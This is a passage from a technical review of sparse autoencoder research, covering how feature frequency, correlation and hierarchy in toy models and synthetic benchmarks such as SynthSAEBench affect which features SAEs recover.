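Reconstruction error can level off while an SAE's decoder directions are still changing. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the decoder directions of TopK SAEs from different runs kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 passes.

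Slow learning of rare features can't explain why BatchTopK failed in the equal version, because no feature there is rare. Poor training settings could be the cause, since BatchTopK seems to work much better on real activations. Song and colleagues trained SAEs several times on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and matched the latents of different runs. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for TopK and 0.77 for BatchTopK. Latents can be consistent across runs and still be wrong, but we wouldn't expect similarity this high if BatchTopK had learned almost arbitrary directions.

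### Which features get a latent

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs enough latents for every feature. When there are too few, feature frequency also affects how the SAE divides the latents among features. Song and colleagues planted 800 features in 20 dimensions, grouped them into ten clusters of 80, and trained TopK SAEs with only 80 latents. For each sample, the generator picked one cluster, choosing the $i$-th ranked cluster with probability $p_i$ proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and activated eight random features from it.

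These features aren't fully independent, because features from different clusters never fire together. A control experiment suggests this made little difference. With equally common clusters, average recovery stayed at about 0.74 whether Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into 1, 10, 50 or 100 clusters.

After training, they matched each latent to a different planted feature and counted how many latents each cluster had received. The counts approximately followed

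$$D_i = 80\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}} .$$

If $\beta$ were 1, a cluster that supplied a third of the samples would get a third of the latents. The fitted values of $\beta$ were all above 1, so common clusters got a larger share of the latents than of the samples. The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted formula.

| Zipf exponent $\alpha$ | Fitted $\beta$ | Samples from the most common cluster | Latents for the most common cluster | Latents for the rarest cluster |
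| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.34 | 34% | 36 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 1.46 | 37% | 43 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 50% | 52 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.26 | 65% | 61 | 0.2 |

As the exponent grows, the latents concentrate on the most common cluster, until the rarest clusters are expected to get none. The fitted $\beta$ doesn't grow with the exponent, so the concentration increases because the data become more unequal, not because the SAE's bias toward common features gets stronger. Even at an exponent of 2.0, the most common cluster has fewer latents than features.

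Common clusters also had better recovery scores, but those scores are hard to interpret. In 20 dimensions, the closest of 800 random features to a random latent typically has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.67, so an average of 0.74 is only slightly better than chance. The latent counts are better evidence, because latents with random directions would match features from all clusters about equally often, giving each cluster around eight latents.

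Song and colleagues also built a much larger dataset, with 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters and a long tail of very rare clusters. With 80 or 160 latents, a latent's frequency was only weakly related to how closely it matched a latent from another run. With 10,000 latents, more frequent latents matched much better. This dataset can't test whether latents recover the true features. Each cluster has about eight features and each sample activates eight, so the features of a cluster almost always fire together. Their values are independent Gaussians, so many other sets of eight directions would produce the same data.

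The same relationship appears in Pythia-160M. The average similarity between runs was 0.51 for TopK latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent latents. Frequent latents are more reproducible, but not necessarily more correct. Absorption lowers the loss when features are nested, so two runs could easily learn the same absorbed latent.

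## How small networks arrange correlated features

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers set the feature directions themselves, either perpendicular or random. A language model learns its own directions, and a feature's direction may depend on which other features fire with it. If so, adding correlations to a generator would still leave its planted directions unrealistic. Researchers have studied this in small networks that compress known features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them.

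### Independent features

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues learns a direction $f_i$ for each feature. A sample in which the features have values $h_i$ becomes the vector $\sum_i h_i f_i$, and the network then reads each value back along the same direction:

$$\hat h_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|f_i\|^2 h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\langle f_i,f_j\rangle h_j+b_i\Big).$$

The term with $h_i$ is the signal from the feature itself, the sum is the interference from other features, and $b_i$ is a learned constant. The ReLU removes negative interference on inactive features, so two features can point in opposite directions without adding error unless both fire on the same sample, which is rare if the features are independent and very sparse. A negative $b_i$ also removes small positive interference, but it lowers a feature's output when that feature is active.

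When Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on 400 independent, equally common features in 30 dimensions, the features formed small regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Different shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so features in one didn't interfere with features in another. To measure how much room each feature had, they calculated

$$D_i=\frac{\|f_i\|^2}{\sum_j\langle \hat f_i,f_j\rangle^2},$$

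where $\hat f_i$ is $f_i$ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i=1$. The value is 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. As the features became sparser, the values clustered at such fractions instead of falling smoothly. Opposite pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain the shapes mathematically in *Spectral Superposition*. They prove that when the features use up all the available room, each must lie within a single subspace of this kind, and classify the shapes that can result. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat geometry was partly peculiar to their toy network.

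### Making one feature rarer

Unequal frequencies alone can distort these shapes. Elhage and colleagues studied five features in two dimensions, each firing on 5% of samples, which normally form a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more common, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

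The pentagon and the pairs each have a loss curve, and the change between them happens where the curves cross. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

The factor of 2.5 applies to five equally important features in two dimensions, and other cases will have other thresholds. But it is far smaller than the 20,000-fold range of frequencies in Korznikov and colleagues' unequal data. A network that compresses features with heavy-tailed frequencies may well leave out many of the rare ones, and an SAE can't recover a feature the network doesn't represent.

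### Features that always or never fire together

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on sets of features that always fired together, with independent values, and on sets in which only one feature could fire at a time. With two pairs in two dimensions, the network put features that fired together at right angles and features that never fired together in opposite directions. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there was no room for right angles everywhere, and the network put the two features in each pair side by side.

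To see why in a smaller case, suppose the network has one dimension for two features, whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. The table gives the squared error, summed over both features and averaged over samples where at least one fires. This calculation isn't in the paper and leaves out the bias.

| Arrangement | Features always fire together | Features never fire together |
| --- | --- | --- |
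| Drop one feature | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Opposite directions | 0.33 | 0 |
| Same direction, each with length 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Opposite directions work perfectly for two features that never fire together, but if both fire, their values partly cancel. If the features share a direction instead, the sum of their values is preserved and only the difference is lost.

Larger networks also tended to represent correlated features at right angles when they had enough dimensions. With two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between features from different sets. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks do the same, the features active in a particular kind of text might hardly interfere with each other, even though the model as a whole uses superposition.

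The network merges correlated features when they fire too often. In an experiment with three correlated pairs, all six features had their own directions when each fired on no more than about 5% of samples. Between 5% and 15%, one pair collapsed into a single direction. Two pairs did between 15% and 20%, and all three did between 25% and 50%. A merged direction represents the pair's principal component, the combination that varies most. When features fired even more often, the network behaved much like principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions with the most variance.

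Merging affects how SAEs should be scored, because a network that has merged two features no longer has separate directions for them in its activations. An SAE that returns one latent for both represents the network correctly, even though the data had two features. But a shared direction doesn't prove that the features are correlated. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension, in which the network can give both the same direction even when they are independent, if both are important and fire often.

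### Real words instead of invented features

The correlated sets above are extreme, since their members either always or never fire together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its correlations from real text, in a setting called Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS). The features are the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears in them and 0 otherwise. There are 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples.

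The network is the same one Elhage and colleagues used, so the researchers still know every feature and can read its direction from the weights. The correlations between features and the power-law distribution of their frequencies come from the text, so the researchers don't have to choose how strongly "January" and "February" are correlated or how much rarer "barometric" is than either.

### When interference helps

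Prieto and colleagues show that interference can help a network reconstruct features, whereas the standard account of superposition treats it only as noise that the network must filter out. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the network has one dimension for both. If each feature's direction has length 0.71, its own signal supplies half of the correct value and interference from the other feature supplies the other half, so the reconstruction is perfect without a ReLU.

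The same thing happens with many features if a few patterns account for their correlations. Take a network without a ReLU and subtract each feature's average value. The best such a network can do is PCA. If the covariance matrix of the features has rank no higher than the number of dimensions $n$, PCA reconstructs every value exactly. Writing $I_i$ for the interference on feature $i$, exact reconstruction means

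$$h_i=\|f_i\|^2h_i+I_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad I_i=(1-\|f_i\|^2)\,h_i .$$

Interference supplies exactly the part of the value that is missing from the feature's own signal. Since $\|f_i\|^2$ is at most 1 here, this contribution never moves the reading in the wrong direction.

A few components capture much of the variance in text, but not all of it. The squared error of a linear network equals the total variance of the components it leaves out. That error can make absent words seem present, so the ReLU and a negative bias are still useful for filtering it out. The same network can both filter out harmful interference and use helpful interference, even for the same word.

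Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours helpful interference. Filtering needs each of the $m$ feature directions to have a length of about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about $m$. The squared lengths for a projection onto $n$ dimensions add up to exactly $n$. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the projection has about a tenth of the squared weight. The smaller penalty is worthwhile only if the projection also reconstructs the words well, which depends on how close the covariance is to low rank. Prieto and colleagues don't give a general rule for which mechanism will dominate.

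### From a circle to opposite pairs

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features arranged in a circle like the months of the year. For each sample, they picked a point on the circle, and features near that point were likely to fire. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

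Six dimensions are just enough to hold twelve features as opposite pairs, which probably explains where the switch happens. Features on opposite sides of the circle rarely cancel each other, because they fire together on only about 0.5% of samples, compared with 13% if they were independent. Extreme sparsity can't be what makes the pairs work, because more than four of the twelve features fire in an average sample with the default settings listed in the paper.

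### Clusters and months in the word data

Prieto and colleagues used UMAP to map the directions learned from real text. UMAP places similar vectors close together on a flat map, though imperfectly. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared weights. Two other mapping methods also showed clusters, but the comparison between networks was based on how the maps looked, not on a measure of clustering.

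The months formed a circle both in a network with 1,000 dimensions and when the researchers applied PCA directly to the month columns of the data, so the circle was already in the correlations. "January" appears with "December" and "February" more often than with "August". As the network got wider, the months became nearly perpendicular, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept their ordered arrangement. The months are more common than the numerals, so the network gives them their own dimensions at smaller widths.

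These patterns resemble the clusters and circles that researchers have found in language models. But even words for which the network reconstructed less than 30% of the variance ($R^2$ below 0.3) clustered by meaning. With 200 dimensions, the science words split into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network reconstructed many of them poorly. Such a network represents the kind of word present more accurately than the specific word. Similar clusters in a language model therefore don't show that it represents each concept in them separately.

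### Which words benefit from their context

The clearest evidence for helpful interference comes from individual words. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. On validation text, the $R^2$ for "Beatles" was above 0.5, and the other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contained it. The network had learned to infer "Beatles" partly from related words, such as the band members' surnames. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and negative bias usually prevented a false positive.

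Similarly, "Christmas" alone produced a reading of only 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" supplied much of the rest. The network therefore reconstructs "Christmas" less well in an unusual context. Such a feature would be awkward for an SAE because the activation contains only a weak signal for the word itself and a stronger one for the words that usually accompany it.

Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words a linear decoder could read from a network with 800 dimensions. At a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most common words passed, and another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear decoder. Presumably the network represented the remaining 5,405 too poorly to pass with either decoder.

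The linear result is weaker evidence for helpful interference than it seems. A linear decoder can also read words that each have almost their own dimension, and 800 dimensions would be enough for 522 words. The same applies to the months, which a linear decoder read with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Other words predict the presence of "March" much less accurately than that, so most of the information must come from the month's own signal. "Beatles" is a better example because the network fails without the context.

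### Words are not a language model's features

BOWS has realistic correlations between words, but a language model's features may not be correlated in the same way. Writers who mention something seldom also name its broader category, so BOWS may contain much less nesting than a language model's features. BOWS also records only which words are present, so it leaves out other features such as grammar and position.

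Prieto and colleagues pool 20 lines or paragraphs into each sample in their main experiments, whereas an SAE receives the activation at a single token, where fewer features are active. They found that with longer passages, each sample had more active features, fewer components explained 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. Helpful interference might therefore be less important at a single token than in the main experiments.

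The main network has one hidden layer and only needs to copy its input. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to report which words had appeared so far in a text. It also developed clusters and arranged the months in a circle. But its task was still to remember words, so this result doesn't show how a network trained to predict the next word would arrange its features.

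They also did not test SAEs on BOWS, although they suggest using it as a benchmark. One difficulty would be scoring, because a latent can get credit for a word it doesn't match. If two correlated words have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7, a latent that matches only the first still gives the second a recovery score of 0.7. The standard recipe seldom has this problem, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are rarely that close.

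### Other causes of a circle

The circle could also come from something other than pairwise correlations between months. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words appear near each other. They assume that, after adjusting for how common each word is, this frequency depends only on the time between the two months. In a table of these adjusted frequencies, each row is the row above shifted by one place. Its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and the slowest sine and cosine together trace a circle.

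Deleting all the month-to-month entries from the table for English Wikipedia did not remove the circle. With a 25,000-word vocabulary and 1,000 dimensions, the months (leaving out "May", which has other meanings) were still in order. Seasonal words explain this, since "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and many other words also vary with the season. A generator that correlates only the twelve month features would therefore omit much of what produces the circle in text.

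*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the argument to other symmetries. In one example, a symmetry between musical chords explains 82% of the co-occurrence structure in Bach's chorales and predicts how embeddings arrange the chords.

A network can also form a circle when its inputs aren't correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained one to add numbers modulo 113, showing it each pair of numbers at most once. The network learned sines and cosines, continuous values that the circle represents, because they are useful for the calculation. Accuracy was still 94% when the researchers kept only the part of the embeddings that held these values, and fell to 3% when they removed that part. To decide whether a generator should produce such a circle from correlated features, one would need to know how the model uses it.

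### Agreement between training runs

If correlations determine how a network arranges its features, networks that start from different random weights should end up arranging them similarly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a toy classification task. The inputs were divided into equal-sized groups, one for each class. The network had to compress the inputs into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then identify the group with the largest sum.

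They trained ten networks for each setting. For each network, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of class directions, then measured how well these similarities correlated between networks. A correlation of 1 means that two networks have the same arrangement, and rotating all of a network's directions together doesn't affect the result.

| Inputs | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
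| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Paired: inputs of two classes fire together | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global: neighbouring classes on a circle often fire together | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With paired inputs, the networks put the two classes of each pair at right angles, but the pairing did not constrain the other angles. That may be why agreement falls as the number of classes grows. Three pairs among six classes fix 3 of the 15 angles, while 45 pairs among 90 classes fix only about 1%. Global correlations affect every angle, so they leave much less freedom in the arrangement.

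Stevinson and colleagues attribute their results to networks avoiding interference between classes that fire together, whereas the networks in BOWS make use of such interference. The tasks differ in that interference from a correlated class makes it harder for a classifier to tell which class is stronger, but can improve a reconstruction. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the effect of correlation depends on the training objective and the distribution of the features. Correlations alone are therefore not enough to predict where a language model places its features.

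Because the agreement is high, a generator with random directions would differ systematically from a trained network. Training more networks and averaging the results wouldn't remove the difference.

In image classifiers trained from scratch, class directions also agreed between runs, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. The agreement disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The fine-tuned networks reached close to 100% accuracy and placed the classes about equally far apart, in an order that varied from run to run. The researchers think the earlier agreement arose because the networks found the same classes hard to tell apart. If so, the arrangement at a given layer depends on correlations in the network's own representations, which earlier layers can change,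 and the statistics of the raw input are only a rough guide to those correlations.

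## Large synthetic generators with correlation, hierarchy and heavy tails

Researchers can also drop several of the standard recipe's assumptions at once and still define every feature themselves. They then have to choose how strongly features are correlated, how many are nested and how rare the rarest are, though nobody has measured these quantities well in a language model.

### An early attempt

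Conjecture's researchers wanted their 2022 toy data to resemble neural activity, so they made some features more common than others and tried to correlate them. To set the firing probabilities, they drew one number per feature from a multivariate Gaussian with a random covariance matrix and converted each number to its percentile, a value between 0 and 1. They multiplied the percentiles by a factor that shrank exponentially from one feature to the next, and rescaled the results to get the right average number of active features. They then used a separate random draw for each feature to decide whether it fired, given its probability.

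This procedure correlates the probabilities, but it correlates the firings only weakly. Suppose the generator draws new percentiles for every sample. A percentile has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so even if two features always have the same percentile, they fire together only

$$\frac{1/4+1/12}{1/4}=\frac43$$

times as often as independent features would. (This calculation isn't in the post, and it ignores the final rescaling.) If the researchers instead drew the percentiles once for the whole dataset, which their description also allows, the features were fully independent. Either way, the SAEs' success on these data is little evidence that they can handle correlated features.

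Conjecture's code was proprietary, but *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy results in 2023 with public code. However, SAEs trained on a small language model behaved differently. On toy data, some latents stopped firing when the SAE was too wide or the penalty too strong, but on the language model this didn't happen even at the largest width tested. SAEs of different widths also agreed with one another less than they did on toy data.

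Conjecture's researchers planned to look for changes to the toy data that would remove these differences. They hadn't tried different levels of correlation, and thought their feature frequencies might be too similar. Their data also had only two features per dimension and no background noise.

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried two of these changes in *Minor sparse coding update*. They used eight features per dimension and made feature frequency decay as a power law instead of exponentially. The toy and language-model results then looked much more alike. The toy data may not have caused the improvement, though, because the researchers had also switched to a far smaller language model, whose main activation vector had 16 dimensions instead of 256. One of them later wrote that the original language-model results probably suffered from too little training, which more realistic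 toy data would not have fixed.

### Correlated firing in SynthSAEBench

The generator that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built for SynthSAEBench also starts from correlated Gaussians, but it uses them to decide directly which features fire. For each sample, it draws a number $g_i$ for every feature, and feature $i$ fires if

$$g_i>\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the intended firing probability and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. A feature that should fire on 5% of samples has a threshold of 1.64, and one that should fire on 25% has a threshold of 0.67. The thresholds set how often each feature fires, and the correlations between the $g_i$ affect only which features fire together.

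If two features always had the same $g_i$, the 5% feature would fire only when the 25% feature did, as in the earlier nested pair, whose firings have a correlation of 0.40. So the method can produce a nested pair, but it can't give a parent several children that never fire together, because children with the same $g_i$ as the parent would also fire with one another. SynthSAEBench therefore adds hierarchy in a separate step.

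With 16,384 features, there are 134 million pairs, too many to set individually. The generator instead draws 25 shared random numbers $\varepsilon_k$ for each sample, and gives each feature fixed random weights $F_{ik}$ on them:

$$g_i=\sum_{k=1}^{25}F_{ik}\,\varepsilon_k+\sqrt{\delta_i}\,\eta_i,\qquad \delta_i=1-\sum_{k=1}^{25}F_{ik}^2 .$$

The last term is random variation specific to feature $i$. The shared numbers act somewhat like topics, each making some features more likely to fire and others less likely. Two features are positively correlated if they tend to respond to these numbers in the same way. The generator needs to store only about 410,000 weights.

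Each feature that fires then gets a magnitude from a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, with negative values set to zero.

### Adding the hierarchy

The features in the hierarchy form trees. The generator works down each tree from the root, applying three rules:

1. If a parent is inactive, all its children are set to zero.
2. If several children of the same parent are active, the generator keeps one at random and sets the others to zero.
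3. The generator multiplies the remaining child's magnitude by the parent's magnitude, divided by the parent's average magnitude.

Suppose the first step activates "animal", "dog", "bird", "poodle" and "eagle". "Dog" and "bird" are both children of "animal", so the generator keeps only one, say "dog". "Eagle" then has an inactive parent, so the generator removes it too, leaving "animal", "dog" and "poodle". When all siblings exclude each other, the active features in a tree form a single path down from the root.

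The third rule reflects the idea that a feature for a dog breed should be stronger when the feature for dogs is stronger. It probably also makes absorption easier. In the small experiments, variation in the parent's strength made complete absorption harder. Here the parent's and child's strengths rise and fall together, so one latent with a fixed mixture of their directions can reconstruct both fairly accurately.

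The first two rules remove firings, so the features in a tree would fire less often than intended. The generator compensates by making them fire more often at the start. For a child with intended probability $p_i$ and a parent with probability $p_P$, the initial probability is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_P}\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_j}{p_P}\Big),$$

up to a maximum of 1, where the sum runs over the child's siblings. The division by $p_P$ makes up for samples on which the parent is inactive, and the factor in brackets makes up for losses to siblings.

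For example, suppose a parent fires on 25% of samples and has four exclusive children that should each fire on 5%. When the parent fires, each child is first activated with probability $0.20\times1.6=0.32$, where 1.6 is the correction for siblings. At least one child is then active on 79% of the parent's samples, and each is equally likely to be kept, so each ends up on 19.7% of the parent's samples, or 4.9% of all samples. Without the correction, each child would fire on only 3.7% of all samples. The correction works well here, but it assumes that siblings are independent before the exclusion rule applies. It also can't work if the children's intended probabilities add up to more than the parent's.

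The same example shows how serious absorption could be in a tree. The parent fires on 25% of samples, and its children together account for 20 of those 25 percentage points. If the children's latents completely absorbed the parent's direction, the parent's latent would fire on only 5% of samples. Its recall would then be 0.20, compared with 0.80 when the parent had a single child that fired on 5% of samples.

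### The standard benchmark

To make results comparable, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released one fixed version, SynthSAEBench-16k. The table compares it with the independent-feature data from Korznikov and colleagues. The table gives the intended firing probabilities, and its count of nested pairs includes only parents and their direct children.

| | Equal frequencies, independent | Unequal frequencies, independent | SynthSAEBench-16k |
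| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 3,200 | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 100 | 768 |
| Average number active | 20 | 20 | 34 |
| Most common feature | 0.625% | 6.3% | 40% |
| Rarest feature | 0.625% | 0.0003% | 0.05% |
| Nested pairs | 0 | 0 | 10,752 |

Each of the 128 trees has a root with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, so the trees contain $128\times85=10{,}880$ features (the paper gives 10,884). All siblings are mutually exclusive. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children.

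Features interfere with each other less in the benchmark than in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. By the same rough calculation as before, interference from the other active features has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{34/768}\approx0.21$ of a typical feature's magnitude, compared with 0.45 in their data. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. This similarity depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard 16,384 features as a reasonable stand-in for the far larger number in a language model.

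Feature frequencies vary less in SynthSAEBench than in measurements of trained models. The benchmark uses a power law with an exponent of 0.5, about half the value found for words and for SAE latents. Across 16,384 features, a pure power law with that exponent would cover only a 128-fold range, so the generator must stretch it to cover the intended 800-fold range. The rarest feature should still fire about 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million training samples. In the unequal data of Korznikov and colleagues, the rarest feature would fire only about 600 times in the same number of samples. SynthSAEBench is therefore a much weaker test of whether an SAE can learn very rare features.

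Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Three quarters of the features then can't have a latent of their own, which makes some hedging likely. They report in the documentation that the 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 active on an average sample.

They also report that some SAE designs classify features better with an L0 of 20 than with an L0 of 25, and they attribute this to absorption. If the latents for many parent features do not activate, fewer latents need to be active, and an SAE that must still activate 25 will activate some wrongly.

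### Labelled probes do better than SAEs

None of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested recovered the features perfectly, and the best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. To test whether the activations contained enough information to do better, the researchers trained a probe on labelled data for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968.

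The two averages don't cover exactly the same features. Each probe detects a feature that the researchers chose, whereas each latent is scored on the feature its decoder direction matches best. But nearly every latent in the best SAE matched a different feature, so the SAE's average doesn't come from scoring a few features many times. The probes also had the advantage of thresholds tuned to maximise F1.

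Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the gap is a limitation of current SAE architectures, but the encoder's share of it comes more from training than from architecture. A probe and a latent in a JumpReLU SAE both take the inner product of the activation with one direction and check whether the result exceeds a threshold, so an encoder with the probes' weights would detect these features just as well. The SAE doesn't learn those weights because it trains without labels, and its loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which absorption and hedging can improve.

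The gap resembles one in language models, where SAE latents also do worse than labelled probes. In both settings, raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take such similarities as evidence that the benchmark is a reasonable proxy, but this evidence is weak because many kinds of data could produce the same similarities. An SAE that activates more latents will generally miss fewer true cases and produce more false positives, whether or not the features are nested.

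The benchmark's scores vary little between training runs, which is its clearest advantage over tests on language models. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published results, the standard deviation of F1 was below 0.005 for every design at an L0 of 20 or 25. Researchers can therefore detect small improvements after training only a few SAEs, each of which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. However, the methods might rank differently on a language model.

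### Why correlation seemed to matter little

To test the effect of correlation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the scale $s$ of the random weights $F_{ik}$ from 0 to 0.25 (the standard value is 0.1). As $s$ grew, explained variance rose for every SAE design except Matryoshka, an exception they attribute to latents that stopped firing. F1 fell slightly, and the match between latents and planted directions showed no clear trend. The rise in explained variance and fall in F1 would be expected if the SAEs mixed correlated features, but the effects were small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that superposition and hierarchy overshadowed the correlations.

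The correlations may simply have been too weak to matter. The following calculation uses the published formulas but isn't in the paper. The weights $F_{ik}$ are random with standard deviation $s$, and the correlation between $g_i$ and $g_j$ is a sum of 25 products of such weights. Its typical size is

$$s^2\sqrt{25}=0.1^2\times5=0.05 .$$

The firings are even less correlated than the Gaussians. If two features each fire on 1% of samples and their Gaussians have a correlation of 0.05, then when one fires, the other fires about 1.4% of the time instead of 1%. The correlation between their firings is about 0.004, roughly a hundredth of the 0.4 in the five-feature experiment from *Sparse but Wrong*.

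Raising the scale doesn't strengthen the correlations much. The squared weights for one feature must add up to less than 1, or no variance would be left for the feature's own random term. If any feature breaks this limit, the generator shrinks all the weights until the largest sum of squared weights is 0.99. With 16,384 features, the largest sum is typically about 2.5 times the average, so the shrinking begins at a scale of about 0.13. Above that scale, the typical correlation stays near 0.08. Without the shrinking, it would be 0.31 at a scale of 0.25.

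By the same calculation, the typical correlation stays below 0.09 however many shared random numbers are used. The published graph appears to conflict with this, because its horizontal axis is labeled "RMS correlation" and extends to at least 0.20. The axis may show the scale parameter instead, or the code may differ from the formulas. If the formulas are right, the experiment compared no added correlation with weak correlation, so its result provides little evidence about strongly correlated features.

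A generator could produce stronger correlations by giving each feature large weights on a few of the shared numbers and zero weight on the rest. Features that depended on the same number would then be strongly correlated, while most other pairs would be independent. This seems closer to language, where features for football terms might be strongly related to one another and hardly related to features for chemistry terms.

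### Changing the other settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried a deeper hierarchy, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. The ranking of SAE designs was broadly the same. But this version has 128 trees of 127 features each, so nearly all the features (16,256) are in trees, compared with two thirds in the standard version. Depth, the number of siblings and the share of nested features all changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

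Making feature magnitudes more variable improved the match between the latents' directions and the planted features but lowered F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that large variations make a feature's direction easier to find but also produce more weak firings that are hard to distinguish from interference.

The most informative experiment varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping 16,384 features. With fewer dimensions, and so a more crowded space, most SAEs explained less variance. The Matching Pursuit SAE explained more, even though its latents matched the planted features less well. It selects latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what is left of the activation. Its result fits the earlier calculation in which random directions, chosen one at a time, gave a good reconstruction.

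None of the reported experiments removes the hierarchy. Setting the correlation scale to zero removes the added correlations but leaves all 10,752 nested pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the best SAE and the probes comes from nesting rather than from superposition, unequal frequencies or too few latents.

One could use the generator to test this by training the same SAE on two versions of the benchmark, with and without the trees, at the same intended frequencies. The correction for lost firings would keep the actual frequencies approximately equal too, but one would have to check this because the correction is less accurate in deep trees. This would be a large-scale version of the comparison between an independent pair and a nested pair. If F1 rose close to 0.974 without the trees, nesting would be the main cause of the gap.

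### Taking structure from text or grammar

Researchers can take correlations from a process that already has structure instead of choosing them directly. Prieto and colleagues, for example, use bag-of-words data whose correlations and frequencies come from Wikipedia text.

A formal grammar can also provide nesting. Its rules specify how to build strings from smaller parts, for example that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and that a noun phrase may contain an adjective. If the grammar allows adjectives only inside noun phrases, every adjective token is also in a noun phrase, so the two properties are nested. If each token has only one part of speech, "adjective" and "noun" exclude each other. The researcher knows every property of every token and can adjust how common the properties are by changing how often each rule applies.

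A researcher can turn these properties into activations in two ways. The first is to give each property a planted direction, as in SynthSAEBench, and score the latents by both direction and firing. The second is to train a small transformer on the strings and apply the SAE to its activations. This is more realistic because the transformer learns its own directions, but the researcher no longer knows what they are. They can still calculate a latent's precision and recall for "adjective", but they can't check whether its decoder direction is correct. A low score might also mean that the transformer never represented the property.

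Conjecture's researchers suggested the related approach of training a transformer on a simple algorithmic task, so that it would have fewer features and their sparsity would be easier to estimate. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues used formal languages to study SAEs in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2025). Korznikov and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that SAE features don't faithfully represent a model's computations.

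A grammar makes fewer choices look arbitrary, because nesting and exclusion follow from its rules. But someone still has to write those rules and choose their probabilities. A small grammar also lacks the range of subjects that people write about, so its features may be correlated quite differently from those of a language model.

### Choosing settings without knowing the true ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, the amount of superposition, the strength of the correlations or the extent of the hierarchy. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", meaning properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include. They chose settings that give activations about the same average length and spread as those in layer 10 of Pythia-160M. But this match is almost no evidence that the correlations or hierarchy are realistic, because one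 could remove the hierarchy entirely and adjust the magnitudes to get the same average length.

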